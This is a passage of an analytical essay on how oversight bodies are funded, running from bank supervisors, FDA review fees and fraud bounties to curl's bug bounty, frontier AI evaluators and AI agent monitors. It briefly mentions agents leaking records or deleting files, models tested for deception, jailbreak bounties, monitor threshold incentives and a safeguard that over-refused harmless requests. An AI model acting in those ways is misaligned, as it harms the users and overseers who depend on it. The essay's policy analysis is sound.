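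The OCC's fees also give it an incentive in the other direction. Supervisors rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and PYMNTS's *OCC Hikes Assessment Rates for Large Banks* reports a surcharge of 50% for banks rated 3 and 100% for those rated 4 or 5. The OCC says the surcharge reflects the extra work weak banks require. Suppose a bank with less than $40 billion in assets pays $1 million a year. Downgrading it to a 3 for two years would bring in an extra $1 million. If the bank would otherwise have stayed for ten more years, driving it away would cost the OCC $10 million. The downgrade would therefore raise the OCC's expected income only if the chance of the bank leaving were below about 9%.

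It is hard to test whether such incentives affect ratings, because strict and lenient supervisors usually oversee different banks. But by law, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings that the two kinds of supervisor gave the same bank. According to the published version, federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly offset this by upgrading them more often.

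The two kinds of supervisor are also funded differently. *Challenges to the Dual Banking System* (Blair and Kushmeider, 2006) explains that states charge the banks they supervise, while the federal supervisors of these banks, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), don't. The more lenient supervisor is therefore the one that depends on the bank's fees, as the client-fee theory predicts.

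The rotation shows that the choice of supervisor changes the rating, because a schedule decides whose turn it is, regardless of the bank's condition. But it can't isolate the effect of the fees, because state and federal supervisors differ in many other ways. The FDIC, for example, insures deposits and bears losses when banks fail, so it has its own reason to be strict. Agarwal and colleagues link the states' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to a lack of resources. They found no support for explanations based on corruption or on examiners hoping to get jobs at the banks.

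A better test of fees would compare similar banks that pay the same supervisor different amounts for reasons unrelated to their risk. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) examines supervisors' funding.

### Drug reviews against a deadline

Drug companies have helped pay for the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since a 1992 law introduced user fees. In return, the agency agreed to deadlines. After Congress tightened them in 1997, the agency aimed to decide 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority ones within six. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months by 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

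Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker examined whether the deadlines led the agency to approve unsafe drugs. They compared the timing of decisions before and after the law, using approval times for new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004 (Harvard Magazine, *Prescription for Error?*, 2008). According to the trade publication MM+M, they found that 14% of 97 drugs approved in the two months before a deadline since 1993 later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others.

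Those percentages amount to roughly 14 drugs in the first group and six or seven in the second, so reclassifying a few drugs would change the ratio a good deal. Carpenter's own estimates for some other outcomes were wide. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008), he said drugs approved just before the deadline were two to seven times more likely to receive serious new warnings on their labels. The agency disputed the study's conclusion, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*

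Another possible explanation is that some drugs have risks that are harder to judge. Reviewers will take longer over these drugs, and the drugs may cause more trouble later even if nobody rushed the review. Comparing approval times before and after the law helps show whether deadlines caused decisions to bunch together, but the drugs in the two groups may still differ.

The study is even weaker evidence about the fees. A company owes its application fee whether the agency approves or rejects the drug, and no rival American agency could approve it instead. In these respects the fee works like a levy. Congress could also have imposed the same deadlines while paying for the reviews out of taxes. If the user-fee law did make reviewers less careful, the likely reason is the promise of faster reviews that came with the fees. Even then, any harm has to be weighed against the benefit to patients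 who got useful drugs sooner.

### The case for levies

A levy makes an industry, rather than taxpayers, pay for the oversight it requires. It can also give an overseer a steadier income than annual legislative votes. That makes it easier to hire and keep specialists, which matters most in technical fields where industry pays well. The budget can also grow with the work. For 2025, the OCC raised its rates by 16% for bank assets above $40 billion, citing the higher cost of supervising the largest institutions, and by 2.65% for everything else.

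An overseer that sets its own levy can also overspend. The American Banker article argues that fees encourage the OCC to read its powers broadly to bring new kinds of firm under its supervision. A single firm may be unable to withhold its levy, but the industry can still lobby for a smaller or friendlier regulator. Compared with a client fee, a levy mainly protects the overseer from pressure in individual cases, such as a plant's threat to hire another auditor.

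### Who pays for New York's AI office

New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to receive developers' safety reports, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Most of the law's duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

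The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes large developers of frontier models pay for the office that administers it. The department charges them "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law, including indirect costs. A large developer can't legally develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying its share. This is a levy in the strict sense, since the developer can't choose another office and the charge doesn't depend on what the office finds.

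If the office costs $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each pays $2 million. If one of them leaves New York because it finds the office too strict, the other four pay $2.5 million each and the office still has $10 million. The OCC would lose the fees of a bank that left for the same reason. The office therefore has little financial reason to be lenient with any one developer, unless so many leave that the rest object to the cost.

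The department decides how much to charge. The Act limits the total to the cost of running the law, but it sets no dollar cap and doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. If only two developers had to pay, with revenues of $45 billion and $5 billion, splitting $10 million equally would cost them $5 million each. Splitting it by revenue would cost them $9 million and $1 million. The OCC, by contrast, publishes a schedule from which a bank can calculate its bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has broad rulemaking powers, so the department could publish a formula too.

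Under the Act, the state's attorney general can sue a large developer for violations such as failing to report a serious incident or breaking its own published safety rules, for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. After a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that doesn't file the required disclosure statement or correct false information in it. If a company pays its assessments late, the office can also charge it an amount equal to what it owes.

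The Act doesn't specify where any of this money goes, so New York's general financial rules will presumably apply. By contrast, Michigan's unemployment law sent penalties to an account that helped fund the agency's operations. Even if the office kept the penalties, it would gain little as long as the department deducted them from the developers' bills, much as some counties cut police budgets when seizures rose. The Act doesn't require such a deduction. If a legislature let the office keep penalties on top of the full levy, the office would gain a financial incentive to find violations.

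The levy does more to protect the office's independence than its ability to find problems. Developers must send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The Act doesn't provide for back-checks of the developers' own tests. It also lets developers hire their own outside evaluators, who are then paid by the companies they check. From January 2028 the office must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, but it doesn't have to disclose how much it charged each developer.

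## Rewards for reporting fraud and software flaws

Concentrix and Medicare auditors decide what counts as a violation, but when an employee reports a fraudulent employer for a bounty, or a programmer reports a flaw in another firm's software, someone else judges the report and pays only if they find it valid. A mistaken report therefore earns nothing unless the checker misses the mistake. But the checker has to read every report, including the worthless ones.

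People may also produce the thing the bounty pays for, as they did under the English reward for catching beggars. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi, worried about plague, offered residents one cent for each rat they killed. As the historian Michael Vann describes in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003), the authorities asked for only the tail so that health officials would not have to handle piles of corpses. Officials then noticed live rats without tails, and found people on the outskirts of the city breeding rats for the reward. The tails were genuine, so inspecting them more carefully would not have helped.

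### Rewards for whistleblowers

The False Claims Act, a Civil War law against defrauding the US government, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf in what is called a qui tam suit. A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically gets 15% to 30% of the recovery. Settlements and judgments under the Act reached $6.8 billion in the year to September 2025, including $5.3 billion from whistleblowers' suits, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

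The government has not collected all of this money. Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) notes that six cases made up nearly 60% of the total, and that judgments worth more than $2.8 billion in three of them are on appeal. Mondaq's *Department of Justice Announces Record-Breaking Year for False Claim Act Cases, Settlements* puts whistleblowers' awards at just over $330 million. That is only about 6% of the $5.3 billion, probably because of the appeals.

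A whistleblower files the suit in secret, and the Justice Department has at least 60 days to investigate. It can then take over the case or leave the whistleblower to pursue it alone, usually for a larger share of any money recovered. The department can also ask the court to dismiss the suit, even after declining to get involved, as Willett (2026) explains in a federal appeals court opinion, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*.

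The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, runs a more conventional bounty, paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when their original information leads to penalties above $1 million. SEC staff decide which tips to pursue, and a whistleblower whose tip they ignore cannot sue in the SEC's place. The SEC can bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, but sending a tip is free. In the year to September 2024 it received almost 25,000 tips, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them, according to its annual report on the programme.

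Larger rewards seem to bring more and better cases. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that whistleblowers filed more False Claims Act suits where their financial incentives were stronger. The government also investigated those suits for longer, and took over and settled a larger share of them, which suggests that the extra suits weren't mostly junk. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of large corporate frauds in health care, where the Act's rewards are often available, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may explain only part of that gap.

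Both studies mainly concern insiders, who may lose their jobs or careers by accusing an employer. That risk discourages weak claims, but it doesn't apply to someone who has never worked for the defendant.

### Lawsuits built from public data

Companies and individuals with no inside knowledge now search public records for signs of fraud and sue over what they find. The Justice Department calls them data miners. A data miner might notice that a business took a pandemic loan to pay 40 employees but that its address was a one-bedroom flat. The business may have lied, or its staff may have worked elsewhere.

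| Year to September | Whistleblower suits filed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 980 |
| 2025 | 1,297 |
| 2026, to the end of April | More than 780 |

Data miners filed more than 45% of these suits, or roughly 1,400, according to the Justice Department's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026). Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026) reports that Paul Perkins, who helped oversee the department's policy on these suits before leaving for a law firm, attributes part of the growth to whistleblowers using AI and data analytics.

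In recent years the government pursued, and recovered money from, about 22% of all whistleblower suits. The Justice Department gives no separate figure for data miners, but it says pandemic loan and relief programmes have led to about 840 settlements and judgments, more than three-quarters of them in cases it started itself. The department takes this as a sign that whistleblowers' suits succeed less often than its own.

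That inference is shaky. At most about 210 of the successes came from whistleblowers, but calculating their success rate requires knowing how many such suits they filed and how many are still pending. The department also has access to loan records that outsiders can't see.

A suit the government declines to join may still have merit. Declined cases produced $2.29 billion in 2025, according to TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*. Much of that probably comes from one case against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) reports that the verdict was $1.64 billion and is still on appeal.

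Wrongful suits can hurt companies even without a trial, because the Justice Department may demand documents and interviews while it investigates. Experts quoted in Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* say AI-assisted searches are exposing more companies to potentially false allegations.

### How the Justice Department screens the suits

On 30 April 2026, the Justice Department launched Fraud Oversight through Careful Use of Statistics (FOCUS). The scheme invites data miners to meet the department's lawyers and explain how they validate their findings, according to *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints*. Data miners can sue without attending a meeting, but the department gives priority to those who learn a programme's rules, look for innocent explanations, and can show why the data suggest a deliberate falsehood.

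Data miners have good reason to want the Justice Department's approval. A court may dismiss a suit that relies entirely on public information, but the government can prevent this by objecting, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Launches FOCUS Initiative, Seeks Data Miners* (2026) explains. A data miner known for careful work may therefore have a better chance of avoiding dismissal.

In May the department set deadlines for reviewing whistleblower suits about fraud in federally funded benefits that states administer. *Accelerating Review and Enhancing Enforcement in Benefits Fraud Matters* (Shumate, 2026) told government lawyers to review new suits within 60 days where possible, and 120 at most. The lawyers must then investigate further, seek dismissal, or let the whistleblower proceed. The memo favours letting whistleblowers litigate simpler, well-supported cases with potential damages below $10 million.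 This moves much of the cost of proving a case from the government to the whistleblower, which should discourage weak suits.

The department has also become more willing to dismiss suits. In September it announced that it would evaluate every whistleblower suit for possible dismissal, according to Sidley's *U.S. Department of Justice Announces Major Justice Manual Revisions on Sub-Regulatory Guidance* (2026). Senator Grassley (2026), who led the effort to strengthen the Act in 1986, cites reports that the department dismissed 25 suits over whistleblowers' objections in 2025, up from about six a year under the previous administration. That is still few compared with the 1,297 suits filed that fiscal year.

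Grassley worries that the department will drop strong cases for reasons unrelated to their merits, perhaps because an agency is embarrassed that it missed the fraud. In November, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Brook Jackson's suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government had argued that the claims lacked merit, but also that they conflicted with public health policy and would be burdensome to litigate. The threat of dismissal probably matters more to an insider who has risked a career on one case than to a data miner with dozens of cases.

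Courts could still end these private suits. On 1 September 2026, the Eleventh Circuit appeals court rejected one constitutional challenge to them but left two others for a lower court to decide, Morrison Foerster reports.

### What happened to curl's bounty

Many software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, and some AI developers offer similar bounties for flaws in their models. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on phones, in cars and on servers. A small team maintains it, partly in their spare time.

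The project began paying bounties in 2019. Over seven years it paid more than $90,000 for 81 discoveries, according to AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws. That is about $1,100 each, which looks cheap for software with billions of users.

Curl's bug bounty became much less worthwhile once AI made reports easy to write. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, wrote that only about 5% of the reports received so far that year had identified a real vulnerability. About 20% seemed to be "slop", meaning worthless AI output. Most of the rest were also invalid, but less obviously written by AI. Three or four maintainers checked each report, often for half an hour or more. At half an hour per person, they spent a combined 30 to 40 hours checking reports for each real vulnerability.

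The project first tried to discourage the slop while keeping the bounty. According to LWN, it asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned offenders, but they could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped a little. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the payments would stop on 31 January.

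The curl project returned to HackerOne, a platform for receiving vulnerability reports, without offering a bounty. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the volume of reports then doubled again, but the share that maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities rose to about 15–16%.

Better AI models are a more likely cause of the better reports than the end of the bounty. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, dates the improvement to around March, and maintainers of dozens of other projects reported the same trend. People also had reasons other than money to report flaws, since researchers get public credit for a confirmed flaw and security companies can use it to advertise.

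AI has since found many real vulnerabilities in curl. The project fixed 18 in its June release, a record at the time, and six of them came from AISLE. It fixed another 22 in October. One of these could have let a malicious server run its own code on a victim's computer, although the attack would have been very difficult. An Anthropic researcher found it using the company's OSS Scanner, which searches free software for flaws. The flaw was one of only three that curl has rated high severity since 2021.

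The AI searches also produced many claims that did not hold up as vulnerabilities.

| Search of curl in 2026 | Problems reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos model, May | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits engineer, probably using OpenAI's models, June | 22 | 1 within about a week |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

The first row comes from Tsai (2026), in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, and the second from Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026. The third comes from Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, which breaks the scanner's reports down into five vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three things that weren't bugs, and one piece of advice that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Only 11% of the reports correctly identified a vulnerability, but 91% identified a real problem.

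The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% isn't strictly comparable with earlier rates. But curl was not paying Anthropic for each flaw. As with HMRC's Child Benefit checks, a detector's threshold can be too low even when no one earns a reward.

Stenberg says slop has practically disappeared since the spring. The maintainers now struggle with large numbers of competent reports, many about combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. They refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest. Since 26 October, they have handled less serious flaws in public so that other people can help.

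### Why paying only for valid reports is not enough

Suppose a project pays $1,000 for each real flaw reported and nothing for other reports. Checking each report costs the project $200. A reporter who cares only about money will send any report that costs less to make than $1,000 multiplied by its chance of being real.

| Cost of making a report | Lowest chance of success worth a try | Reports per real flaw, at that chance | Checking cost per real flaw |
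|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 40% | 2.5 | $500 |
| $20 | 2% | 50 | $10,000 |
| $2 | 0.2% | 500 | $100,000 |

The last column is a worst case, because many reports will have a better chance than the minimum. Still, the reporter in the bottom row breaks even while the project spends a hundred times the bounty on checking. Cutting the bounty to $100 would raise the minimum chance for a $2 report to 2%, but it would discourage anyone whose careful work costs $400.

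Rewards for reporting fraud are much larger. The pandemic settlements and judgments averaged about $1 million, so a 20% share would be $200,000. If a suit costs a data miner $10,000 to prepare and pursue, it is worth bringing when the chance of success is above 5%. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the minimum falls to 0.5%, or 0.7% with a court filing fee of about $400.

### Deposits, fees and reputations

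Requiring a deposit that is returned only if the report is valid can discourage speculative reports. With a $1,000 bounty and a $200 deposit, a report that costs $2 to produce is worth sending only if its chance of being valid is above about 17%. A nonrefundable $200 fee would raise that minimum to about 20%, but it would also take $200 from everyone who sends a valid report. With the deposit, someone who is 90% sure of a finding loses only $20 on average.

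Deposits create a conflict of interest if the checker keeps the forfeited money. A project that wrongly rejected a valid report would save the $1,000 bounty and keep the $200 deposit. It therefore has a reason to reject good reports, much as an agency that keeps the penalties it collects has a reason to accept bad accusations. An independent body could hold the deposits and settle disputes, but it would also need funding.

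The rules also have to cover reports that are useful but not quite valid. Suppose OSS Scanner's 45 reports had each cost $2 and required a $200 deposit. The reporter would have earned $5,000 from five bounties but lost $8,000 on 40 deposits, for a net loss of $3,090. If the project had returned deposits for ordinary bugs, the reporter would have lost only four deposits and made $4,110.

A project can also limit how many reports a person may have open at once based on their reputation, perhaps one for newcomers and several for trusted reporters. This is a small burden on an honest newcomer, but it works poorly where anyone can open a new account in minutes. Excluding newcomers isn't a good solution either, since most of curl's reports come from people reporting to the project for the first time. Reputation should work better for fraud suits, because a whistleblower generally needs a lawyer,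 and lawyers can't easily start again under a new name.

Deposits would help curl much less now that most of its reports describe real problems, because reporters would expect to get their money back. The maintainers need each report to take less of their time. Stenberg asks reporters to begin with a short explanation in their own words and include a working demonstration and, if possible, a fix. Building the demonstration used to take a lot of skill, but AI has made it easy. If these steps cut the cost of checking a report from $200 to $50, the project could check four times as many reports for the same money.

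## Who pays for outside testing of frontier AI

AI developers pay bounties too, but in most outside testing of the leading models, a developer invites a small organisation to examine a model, often before release, and supplies money, access or both. A wrongful flag here means reporting a danger that the model does not pose. Critics mostly worry that testers will fail to report real dangers, as Gujarat's auditors under-reported pollution when factories hired them.

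Some outside testers are red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Others review the developer's own methods or measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treats red teaming as separate from this other work because red teaming aims to stress-test particular safeguards.

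### What system cards reveal

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes how they tested it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to its evaluator and the evaluator's funders.

Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal and about 166 were external, or roughly two external evaluations per card. The same outside evaluators tend to appear on several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders recurs far more often than expected by chance.

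These counts are a poor measure of scrutiny, because a test that takes an afternoon counts the same as one that takes three months. Developers also write the cards and can leave tests out. The study covers only funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so financial ties to developers may be more extensive than it found.

If one large donor loses interest in a kind of test, several evaluators may drop it together, though a shared funder doesn't prove bias. Epoch AI, a research group that builds and runs AI benchmarks, lists $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article, points out that one of Coefficient Giving's founders, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The article found no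 evidence that these ties had influenced any grant. Its estimate that Coefficient Giving supplies 30–40% of AI safety funding is shaky because it gives the same $336 million total for two different sets of grants.

The article also describes SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices and gets most of its money from an early investor in Anthropic. SaferAI has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, which a rater serving that investor's interests would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic still ranks first, and an investor may care more about the ranking than the score.

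Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models with public money rather than developers' fees, but they still need developers' permission to examine an unreleased model.

### Charging developers or refusing their money

OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors in cash, credits for using its models, or both. It says payment never depends on the results. Some assessors turn the money down.

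Some organisations refuse money from AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, says it has not accepted any. It relies mainly on donations and will not take them from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Barnes, had earlier described a looser policy that allowed donations from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

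Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, thinks evaluators should charge. It generally asks clients to pay fair market value, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo rejects any fee that depends on the outcome and accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

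FAR.AI, another nonprofit, charges private developers so that it doesn't subsidise them, according to *We are committed to transparency*. The concern is reasonable, because if a charity pays for $500,000 of staff time to test a company's model, it has in effect given that money to a company that could easily afford the bill.

But the fee makes the company a client, and there are very few frontier developers. If an evaluator had four of them as clients, all paying the same fee, losing one would cut its income by a quarter. An auditor with 15 equal clients, the maximum in Gujarat, would lose a fifteenth. Even when the fee is fixed, the evaluator has a reason to shade its results because it wants the next contract.

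Red teamers paid by the hour, like the police who reviewed Miami-Dade's bus clips, earn nothing extra for looking harder. The developer has to rely on their professional pride or their wish to be hired again.

METR doesn't rely on developers for fees, but it does rely on them for access. They give it large amounts of free use of their models, and they can refuse to share an unreleased model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR did without the companies' involvement, but anyone can download those models.

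METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR needed good relations with companies and so, among other things, gave them a way to leave quietly. This can make the published results look better than the full set, because readers don't learn who dropped out. The 2026 paper *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that the developer controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or merely agrees to one.

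Developers' money can also bias tests towards high scores. OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. It owns all 300 and has the questions and solutions for all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. A developer wants its model to do well at mathematics and badly at designing weapons, so an evaluator who wanted to please it would overstate the model's mathematical ability and understate its ability to design weapons.

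The 50 withheld questions work as a back-check. If a model does much better on the other 250, it may have seen the answers to those. With only 50 questions, though, chance could easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points, so the check would catch only a large advantage.

Illinois's SB 315, like New York's RAISE Act, leaves developers to hire their own outside checkers. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to independently audit their compliance.

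### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the team with equipment and workspace.

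In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training.

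| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's own funders | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's own funders | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No payment from OpenAI, which covers computing, devices and workspace | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |
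| Apollo at OpenAI | Probably OpenAI; the fee does not appear to be public | Redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Goodfire will publish some findings, but mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

The entry for Apollo is inferred from its usual policy of charging. The sample contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 make the agreement itself confidential. If the new contract does the same, Apollo would need OpenAI's permission to reveal its fee.

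Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. The same article cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Even a 1% chance of a sale at that price would be worth $50 million to Goodfire's owners, probably far more than any testing fee. The refusal suggests that the owners are not eager to sell, but a rule against contingent fees would not address the conflict of interest that a possible sale creates.

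Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It is also working with SecureBio, which tests biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish. Accenture is so large that one testing contract would barely affect its income, although it may hope to sell the developer other services.

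### What developers can withhold

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison before the companies announced any detailed terms, arguing that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. An American bank can sometimes change its supervisor, but it cannot operate without one. Gyges also quoted METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. A ban on corporate money does not remove those ties.

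METR has nonetheless published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. In November it reported that AI was significantly speeding up the company's research, which led to calls for new regulation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers can see what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what it shows.

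Some of OpenAI's arrangements with outside testers are temporary. Apollo's team of six has four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has six weeks from early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce takes no fee, but it may therefore be negotiating for more access while it finishes its report, and harsh findings could put that access at risk.

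Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out some protections. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. However, if Transluce finds that an internal-only model is far more deceptive than the released ones, it can tell the committee but not the public.

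Transluce will also describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. The standard covers access to models, pay that depends on results, and when staff should step aside, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it without prior approval. An employee who wanted to raise a problem discreetly would therefore have good reason not to contact Apollo.

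Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Under these limits, an assessor could miss problems regardless of how it is paid.

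### Bounties for getting past safeguards

No evaluator of frontier models appears to have published a contract that pays it by the number or severity of its findings. Developers pay per catch mainly through bounties, where they tend to define a finding narrowly.

In early 2025, Anthropic described a bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions, in this case ten. Anthropic estimated that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none succeeded on all ten.

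That February, Anthropic let the public attack a newer version for a week. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. That is about $15 for each of the estimated 3,700 hours participants spent, although most of them earned nothing. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in a further programme with HackerOne.

In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Such terms make sense when the findings could help someone build a weapon, but they let the developer decide whether the public learns the results.

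The developer also judges the findings it would have to pay for, but the temptation to reject valid ones is probably weak, since $25,000 is very little to a frontier developer and an unfixed jailbreak could do serious harm. False claims are easier to detect than they were for curl, because the developer can repeat the attack and see whether the model answers. Someone still has to judge whether a vague or partly wrong answer would help an attacker.

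A more serious limitation is that these bounties pay only for harmful requests that get through, not for harmless ones that the safeguard blocks. The system that survived Anthropic's first bounty was a complete success by that measure, but it refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

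## How to pay for AI monitoring and red teams

A company that lets AI agents work on its systems may hire a monitor, a firm that reads records of what the agents did and flags sessions that look harmful. If the company pays only for catches, the fee doesn't account for harmless sessions that the monitor flags, just as Anthropic's jailbreak bounties didn't account for harmless requests that a safeguard blocked.

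### One monitor and two thresholds

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a month, and in 100 of them an agent does harm, perhaps by leaking customer records or deleting files it should have left alone. At a strict threshold, the monitor catches 70 of these and also flags 1,000 harmless sessions. At a loose threshold, it catches 90 and flags 20,000 harmless sessions.

| Monitor's monthly income | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
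|---|---|---|
| $10 per flag | $10,700 | $200,900 |
| $1,000 per confirmed catch, client pays for checking | $70,000 | $90,000 |
| $1,000 per confirmed catch, monitor pays $5 per flag checked | $64,650 | −$10,450 |

A monitor paid per flag earns almost 19 times as much at the loose threshold, where more than 99% of its flags are wrongful, as at the strict one. Paying only for confirmed catches shrinks that gap, but the monitor still earns more at the loose threshold if the client pays for checking. If the monitor pays for checking, it earns more at the strict threshold. Who pays for checking can therefore determine which threshold is more profitable for the monitor, even if the price of a catch stays the same.

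The loose threshold is sometimes better than the strict one. It catches 20 more harmful sessions but requires 19,020 more checks, so each extra catch costs $4,755. If a harmful session does $50,000 of damage, the client should want the loose threshold, but a monitor that earns $1,000 per catch and pays for its own checks won't use it unless the client raises the fee above $4,755. If each wrongful flag also costs a user $5 in lost time, the extra catches are worthwhile only if each prevents more than $9,505 of damage.

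Somebody also has to confirm that what the monitor reports is harmful. The monitor would be tempted to call almost anything harmful, and the client, like a software project judging bug bounty reports, would save money by rejecting the monitor's reports. A large fee might even tempt a dishonest monitor to open an account, talk an agent into misbehaving, and collect the fee.

### AI monitors trained on reward

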